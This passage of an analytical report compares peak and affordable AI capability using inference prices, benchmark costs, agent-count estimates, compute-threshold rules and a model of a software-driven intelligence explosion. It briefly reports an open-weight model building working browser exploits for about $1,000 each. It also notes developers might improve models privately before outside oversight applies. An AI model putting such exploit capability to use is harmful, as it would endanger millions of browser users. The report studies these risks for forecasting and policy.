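Launch margins can also make the speed-up look more dependent on spending than it was. The break-even formula subtracts the points gained from the rising cost of record-setting models. If their prices triple each year but growing margins account for a factor of 1.5, their running cost only doubles. At 7 points per tenfold increase in cost, the formula should then subtract 2.1 points a year instead of 3.3.

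Developers pay the running cost of their own models, not the list price, so they can afford a given score earlier than their customers. If running costs are half the list price and prices fall 13-fold a year, developers are about three months ahead. They may also use their own models heavily, since Stewart describes OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding as soaring. The advantage is smaller when chips are scarce, because a chip that runs an internal agent can't serve a paying customer.

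Large customers also often pay less than the list price. Zhu notes that discounts for stored input, bulk jobs and long contracts have grown, so actual prices fell faster than posted ones. This error is in the opposite direction to those from subsidies and launch margins, and there is no public data on its size.

### When scores differ from useful work

Epoch AI's Denain suspects that small models do worse in use than on tests. If so, the measured fall in costs overstates how quickly real ability gets cheaper. Suppose that, to match an older model in real work, a buyer needs a new model that costs three times as much as one that only matches the older model's score. The first year's 13-fold saving then shrinks to about fourfold. In later years the saving is 13-fold again, unless the gap between tests and real work keeps widening.

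Some evidence suggests that benchmarks reflect more than test-taking skill. Across 69 models, Zhu's ability scale had a rank correlation of 0.70 with people's votes on LMArena. Prices also fell steeply on the analog-circuit questions, which developers probably had less reason to train for than GPQA Diamond. But LMArena voters choose between two short answers, which is a weak test of whether a cheap agent can finish a long job.

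Benchmark costs also leave out most of the work around the model. In a comment on the summary by Roodman and Bye, a reader called Mira lists retries, supporting software, automatic checks and the person who approves the result, and predicts that the full cost falls much more slowly than 13-fold a year. Some newer tests include part of this work. Arize used an Artificial Analysis benchmark of long office tasks to compare models by the cost of one fully correct result, and found that the most capable model was not the most economical.

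As inference gets cheaper, human checking soon makes up most of the total cost. Suppose a task costs $10 in inference and $5 in an employee's time to check it. After a 13-fold fall in price, the inference costs 77 cents and the total is $5.77, so the whole job is only 2.6 times cheaper. Checking also changes the comparison with human workers. An agent that does an hour of work for 3% of a $120 hourly wage costs $3.60. Five minutes of an engineer's time to review the result adds $10, which raises the total to 11% of the wage.

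Better models may reduce this cost by making fewer mistakes. In the $15 example, another 13-fold fall in price would save 71 cents in the second year, while a model that halved the checking time would save $2.50. A chart of benchmark scores against inference cost would show only the first saving.

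## Whether peak or affordable capability matters more for forecasts

Peak capability matters more when one success is enough or whoever is paying has a very large budget, and affordable capability matters more when the effect depends on how many times people can run a model. Most forecasts clearly need one or the other, but forecasts of AI speeding up its own development need both.

| Outcome | Budget that matters | Measure to use |
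|---|---|---|
| A dangerous capability first appears | The most any actor would spend on one attempt | Peak |
| A major scientific result | What a company or funder would pay once | Peak |
| A leading developer first automates a research task | The developer's own spending | Peak |
| AI research keeps accelerating on a fixed stock of chips | Computation per research task | Both |
| AI replaces paid work | What a person would earn for the task | Affordable |
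| Many people misuse a model | What an individual can spend | Affordable |
| Millions of agents run at once | Computation per agent | Affordable |

### When one success is enough

If a company pays $1 million for a correct proof of an important theorem and publishes it, everyone else gets the result for free, so the average cost of a mathematical answer hardly matters. Ord points out that a user can spend 1,000 times as much inference on a hard mathematics problem as on an easy one, whereas a model that costs ten times more to run raises the cost of every answer.

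The inference budget also matters when assessing dangerous capabilities. A test with a budget below 30 million tokens would not have shown that a model could finish the AI Security Institute's simulated cyberattack. Ord expects heavy reliance on inference to make stolen model weights less valuable to a thief who wants to run the model at scale, because the thief still has to pay for the computation. But someone who needs only a few dangerous answers can afford to spend heavily on each, which makes more models good enough for the purpose.

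Leading developers can also afford expensive attempts. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. That would pay for nearly 200,000 runs at $50,000 each, although the same money also has to cover training and customers' use. On any single research problem, developers are therefore limited more by the model's ability than by its price. Epoch's InnovationEval benchmark tests whether frontier models can automate AI research, and Stewart reports that they can't yet.

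### When scale matters

Ord argues that the first AI systems to match people at a job could cost more than human workers. Policymakers could then see demonstrations, and researchers could study the systems, before the systems changed the economy. If the systems were cheap from the start, their owners could use the profits to buy more chips and run more copies.

Redwood's cost ratio of about 3% suggests that agents can be cheap when they first manage a task, at least on METR's software tasks. Employers would then not have to wait for prices to fall, so peak capability would be a good guide to when automation becomes economical. Ord's concern applies better to record-setting runs like the o3 preview's, which cost far more than a person would charge.

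Inference cost also determines how many agents the world's chips can run. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) summarises an Epoch AI estimate of how many agents the chips produced from 2025 through 2027 could run. Because a shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits chip production, Epoch projected memory shipments, converted them into the equivalent number of Nvidia GB300 chips, and multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run at once.

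The result is 30 to 170 million agents on frontier models. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, as much as 4.2 full-time employees, so these agents would work as many hours as roughly 140 to 700 million people, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. The same chips could run 1.9 billion agents on the cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro, enough to match the hours of 8 billion full-time workers.

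These figures measure hours rather than useful work. Agents can work much faster than people, but the quality of their work varies. Delays in building data centres could keep some chips idle, and there may be too little demand for the computing. If only a fifth of it served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. By comparison, leading developers' revenue would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if it kept growing fivefold a year.

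Longer reasoning reduces the number of agents a given set of chips can run. Ord calculates that using 100 times as much inference per task cuts the number of tasks the chips can handle to 1% of what it was. On Epoch's figures, that would leave the equivalent of 300,000 to 1.7 million frontier agents.

More chips can offset part of this. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that raw computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that capacity to run agents has recently grown faster, at 4.6-fold in a year. At that rate, if the computation behind each record-level task tripled every year, the number of such tasks the world could run would grow only about 1.5-fold a year. If it grew sixfold, the number would fall by almost a quarter.

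Misuse by many people also depends on price, but some kinds of mass harm do not. In an Epoch AI test that Stewart describes, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. An individual criminal can afford that, and because Firefox has more than 200 million users, one successful attack could reach many victims. Even a much higher price might not have protected them. Fraud that needs a separate long conversation with each victim is more sensitive to price.

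### Whether small budgets catch up

If models on small budgets eventually come close to the best ones, the choice of measure matters only for a while. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that they will, because each further increase in computation improves a model less. They measure ability by loss, which is how badly a model predicts the next token of human text, and use a published formula for it:

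L = 1,070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is the computation used in training, in single arithmetic operations (FLOP), and 1.7 is the loss that no amount of training removes. In their example, one developer always spends $1,000 on training a model. Another starts at $1,000 and raises its spending about 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit equally from better hardware (1.4-fold a year) and better algorithms (2.8-fold). Putting these rates into the formula gives:

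| Years | Leader's spending | Removable loss, $1,000 model | Removable loss, leader | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 |
| 3 | About $45,000 | 0.450 | 0.249 | 0.201 |
| 10 | About $340 million | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 |
| 15 | About $200 billion | 0.036 | 0.002 | 0.034 |

The gap is widest after a little over three years. It then shrinks even though the leader spends far more, because the leader has almost no reducible loss left while the small model is still improving.

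A second version of the model fixes what a user pays per token instead of what a developer pays for training. Small budgets catch up faster here because the model size a user can afford grows ninefold a year. That rate comes from Epoch's 2025 estimates of token prices, which leave out the cost of longer answers. As evidence, Gundlach and colleagues compare the best model on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with the best one priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens. The gap was largest in 2023–2024 and then narrowed.

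The main assumption is that every model learns to predict the same fixed body of text. This does not hold for reinforcement learning, where models learn from their own attempts and can pick up skills that human text rarely shows. Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain about this case. They also make an exception for competition, where a slightly better player can win most of the time.

Small differences in per-step accuracy also matter more on long tasks. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 36% of 20-step tasks, compared with 12% at 90% accuracy per step.

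The Meek Models argument fits progress before 2024 better than progress since. Much of the improvement in reasoning models comes from reinforcement learning, and on GPQA Diamond, scores at constant cost have risen only half as fast as scores without a cost adjustment. The argument remains plausible for abilities where the best models stop improving, because a cheap model then only has to reach a fixed level.

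Until a capability becomes affordable on a small budget, only a few large organisations have it. Gundlach and colleagues call this period a "governance window", in which trusted developers can gain experience and design safeguards before the capability spreads. A small group can also use the period to accumulate power.

### Rules based on training computation

Several laws use training computation to identify the most capable models. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's law uses a threshold of 10²⁶. Ord warns that heavy inference could weaken such rules. For example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, below both thresholds, might use 10,000 times more inference to perform like one trained with 10²⁷.

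Ruiloba Portilla tested this concern as a fellow with the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), though the conclusions aren't necessarily MIRI's. The team has proposed an international agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and additional training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that such thresholds are still useful, because models with more training scored higher at any number of tokens, and in every period scores stopped improving beyond some number of tokens.

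Ruiloba Portilla's estimate of how much extra inference is needed to offset less training is close to Ord's, which is 10,000 times as much inference for a thousandfold saving in training. Ruiloba Portilla estimates 25 times as much inference for each tenfold saving, or about 16,000 times as much for a thousandfold saving. However, the token counts given for GPQA Diamond, 111,300 and 1.6 million, differ only 14-fold, and using that ratio instead of 25 would lower the result to about 3,000.

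They differ more on whether a small model could keep improving over such a large increase. The plateaus Ruiloba Portilla reports are evidence against this, but the analysis doesn't cover making many attempts and selecting the best, and the maximum useful number of tokens has generally grown over time. Ord accepts that plateaus exist but notes that developers keep pushing them back, and that o3 could use 10,000 times as much computation as o1-mini.

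Ord suggests testing models with realistic inference budgets, which the EU's code of practice already requires developers to take into account. He doesn't recommend abandoning thresholds, but regulators could also set a lower one for models trained to reason at length, or rely more on direct tests of capability. The EU's law allows regulators to rely more on direct tests, but California's doesn't.

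The thresholds will also become less selective as training runs get larger. Epoch AI projected about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A fixed threshold could then cover many ordinary models and still miss a smaller one that someone runs at great expense.

Public records may also understate peak capability if developers turn each model's long reasoning into training data for the next. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero improved at the board game Go this way. With search, its final version reached a rating of 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search, it still reached 3,055, which is professional level.

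Ord says it isn't clear that this would work for language models. If it did, a company's best model could improve a great deal before outsiders saw it, since the EU's duties apply only once a model is on the market. Ruiloba Portilla finds this worry harder to dismiss than the first, because models are getting smaller relative to their training budgets and cheaper to run. Both trends make training data cheaper to generate, but they don't show that any developer is running such a loop.

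### Why a rich developer still needs cheap inference

A developer can afford to run its best model on one research problem, but its chips limit how many copies it can run at once. Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, models how this limit affects a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating without more chips or human researchers.

The model separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of inference computation. Doing an already automated task better counts as efficiency, so the distinction isn't quite the one between peak and affordable capability.

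Each of them limits research output:

output ≤ L + X

output ≤ L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

L is the number of human researchers, X is the number of researchers whose work the chips can do, and α is the share of tasks that AI can do. The remaining term, σ, measures how easily progress on one task makes up for lack of progress on another, and Tadepalli sets it at 0.61.

Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and enough chips to do the work of another 1,000. Even if AI can do every task, output can't exceed twice what the researchers produce alone. If AI can do only half the tasks, output can't exceed about six times that level, no matter how cheap AI becomes, because people still have to do the other half.

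For an explosion, both limits have to rise fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Tadepalli expresses this as two ratios that must both exceed 1:

efficiency return = g_ν / g_R

capability return = k × s × g_h / ((1 − σ) × g_R)

The growth rates are in log points a year. Research staff at leading developers grew at g_R = 0.86, or about 2.4-fold, and efficiency at g_ν = 0.92, or about 2.5-fold. METR's time horizon grew at g_h = 1.93, and Tadepalli attributes a share s = 0.46 of that to better software rather than more computation. The last term, k = 1.31, describes how research hours are spread across short and long tasks. At that value, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that previously only people could do.

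The capability return is about 3.5, well above 1, but the efficiency return is only 1.07. Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of values from the plausible ranges. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of draws, only the capability return did in 37%, only the efficiency return did in 7%, and neither did in 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, and is more confident in the finding that efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of draws.

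Even that result depends on which efficiency data one trusts. The efficiency return exceeds 1 only if efficiency grows more than 2.4-fold a year. The MIT group's estimate of 3.2-fold for the best open-weight models gives a return of about 1.4. Roodman's 13-fold price fall gives about 2.6 after removing a 30% yearly fall in hardware costs, but that figure still includes any decline in profit margins. One of the training estimates in Tadepalli's average is only 0.09 log points a year, which gives a return of about 0.1.

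The model also leaves out the computation needed for experiments, which could be a serious bottleneck, and in it, AI never automates research completely. Tadepalli suggests that a government wanting to slow AI progress could target efficiency, since reducing the efficiency return by about 6% would rule out an explosion in the model. But a regulator couldn't tell whether it had done this, because the 95% interval for that return runs from 0.45 to 2.52.

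The number of copies matters in other forecasts of automated research too. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, at 50 times human thinking speed, on 6% of its compute. If each copy needed 100 times as much compute, the same chips could run only 10,000.

### Using both series in one forecast

A forecast of when a capability becomes affordable starts with the date when any model is likely to reach it at any price and adds the delay before a buyer can afford it, using the same formula as for record scores. If the first price is already within the buyer's budget, the delay is zero.

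Suppose an AI first completes a task for $50,000, and a person would do it for $500. The table gives the delay for this case and several variations, valuing a person's time at $120 an hour:

| Case | Price fall needed | At 13-fold a year | At 5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 against $500 | 100-fold | 1.8 years | 2.9 years |
| A person spends an hour checking the result | 132-fold | 1.9 years | 3.0 years |
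| The AI succeeds in half its attempts | 200-fold | 2.1 years | 3.3 years |
| Finishing sooner is worth an extra $5,000 | 9-fold | 10 months | 16 months |
| The AI costs 3% of human pay from the start | None | No delay | No delay |

The cost of checking and failed attempts changes the forecast date by only a few months, because prices fall so fast. The rate at which prices fall matters much more, and for a particular job it may differ a lot from the benchmark average.

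An AI that costs more than a person can still be worth buying if it works faster. A company losing thousands of dollars an hour during an outage won't wait two years for a cheaper model. But long reasoning can eliminate the speed advantage. Ord cites an estimate that AI works 10 to 100 times as fast as people, so a model that has to think 100 times as long could end up slower than a person.

Quality can justify a higher price too. If a mistake costs $100,000, reducing its probability from 3% to 1% is worth $2,000 per task, four times the person's pay in the example. If no model does the job well enough, the employer has to wait for peak capability to improve, even if agents cost only a few percent of human pay. When Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work in November 2026, none met its standard for an employee, not even the two that top its capabilities index.

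The same method works with index scores. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November 2026. At the recent pace of 15.5 points a year, the record would reach 190 near the end of 2027, which is the relevant date for forecasting first discoveries or new dangers. Scores at small budgets would reach 190 near the end of 2028 if they trail by a constant year, or in spring 2029 if the delay is one year now and grows by five months every year. All three dates could be too late, because Fable 5.2 scored above the previous trend for reasoning models.

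Forecasters can predict affordable capability in the near term without predicting new records. If prices keep falling 13-fold a year, much of what ordinary users will be able to afford in two years is already possible at about 170 times the price they will pay. Evaluators can look for it by testing today's best models on very large budgets. These tests would still miss capabilities that developers keep private and any that first appear in cheap new models.
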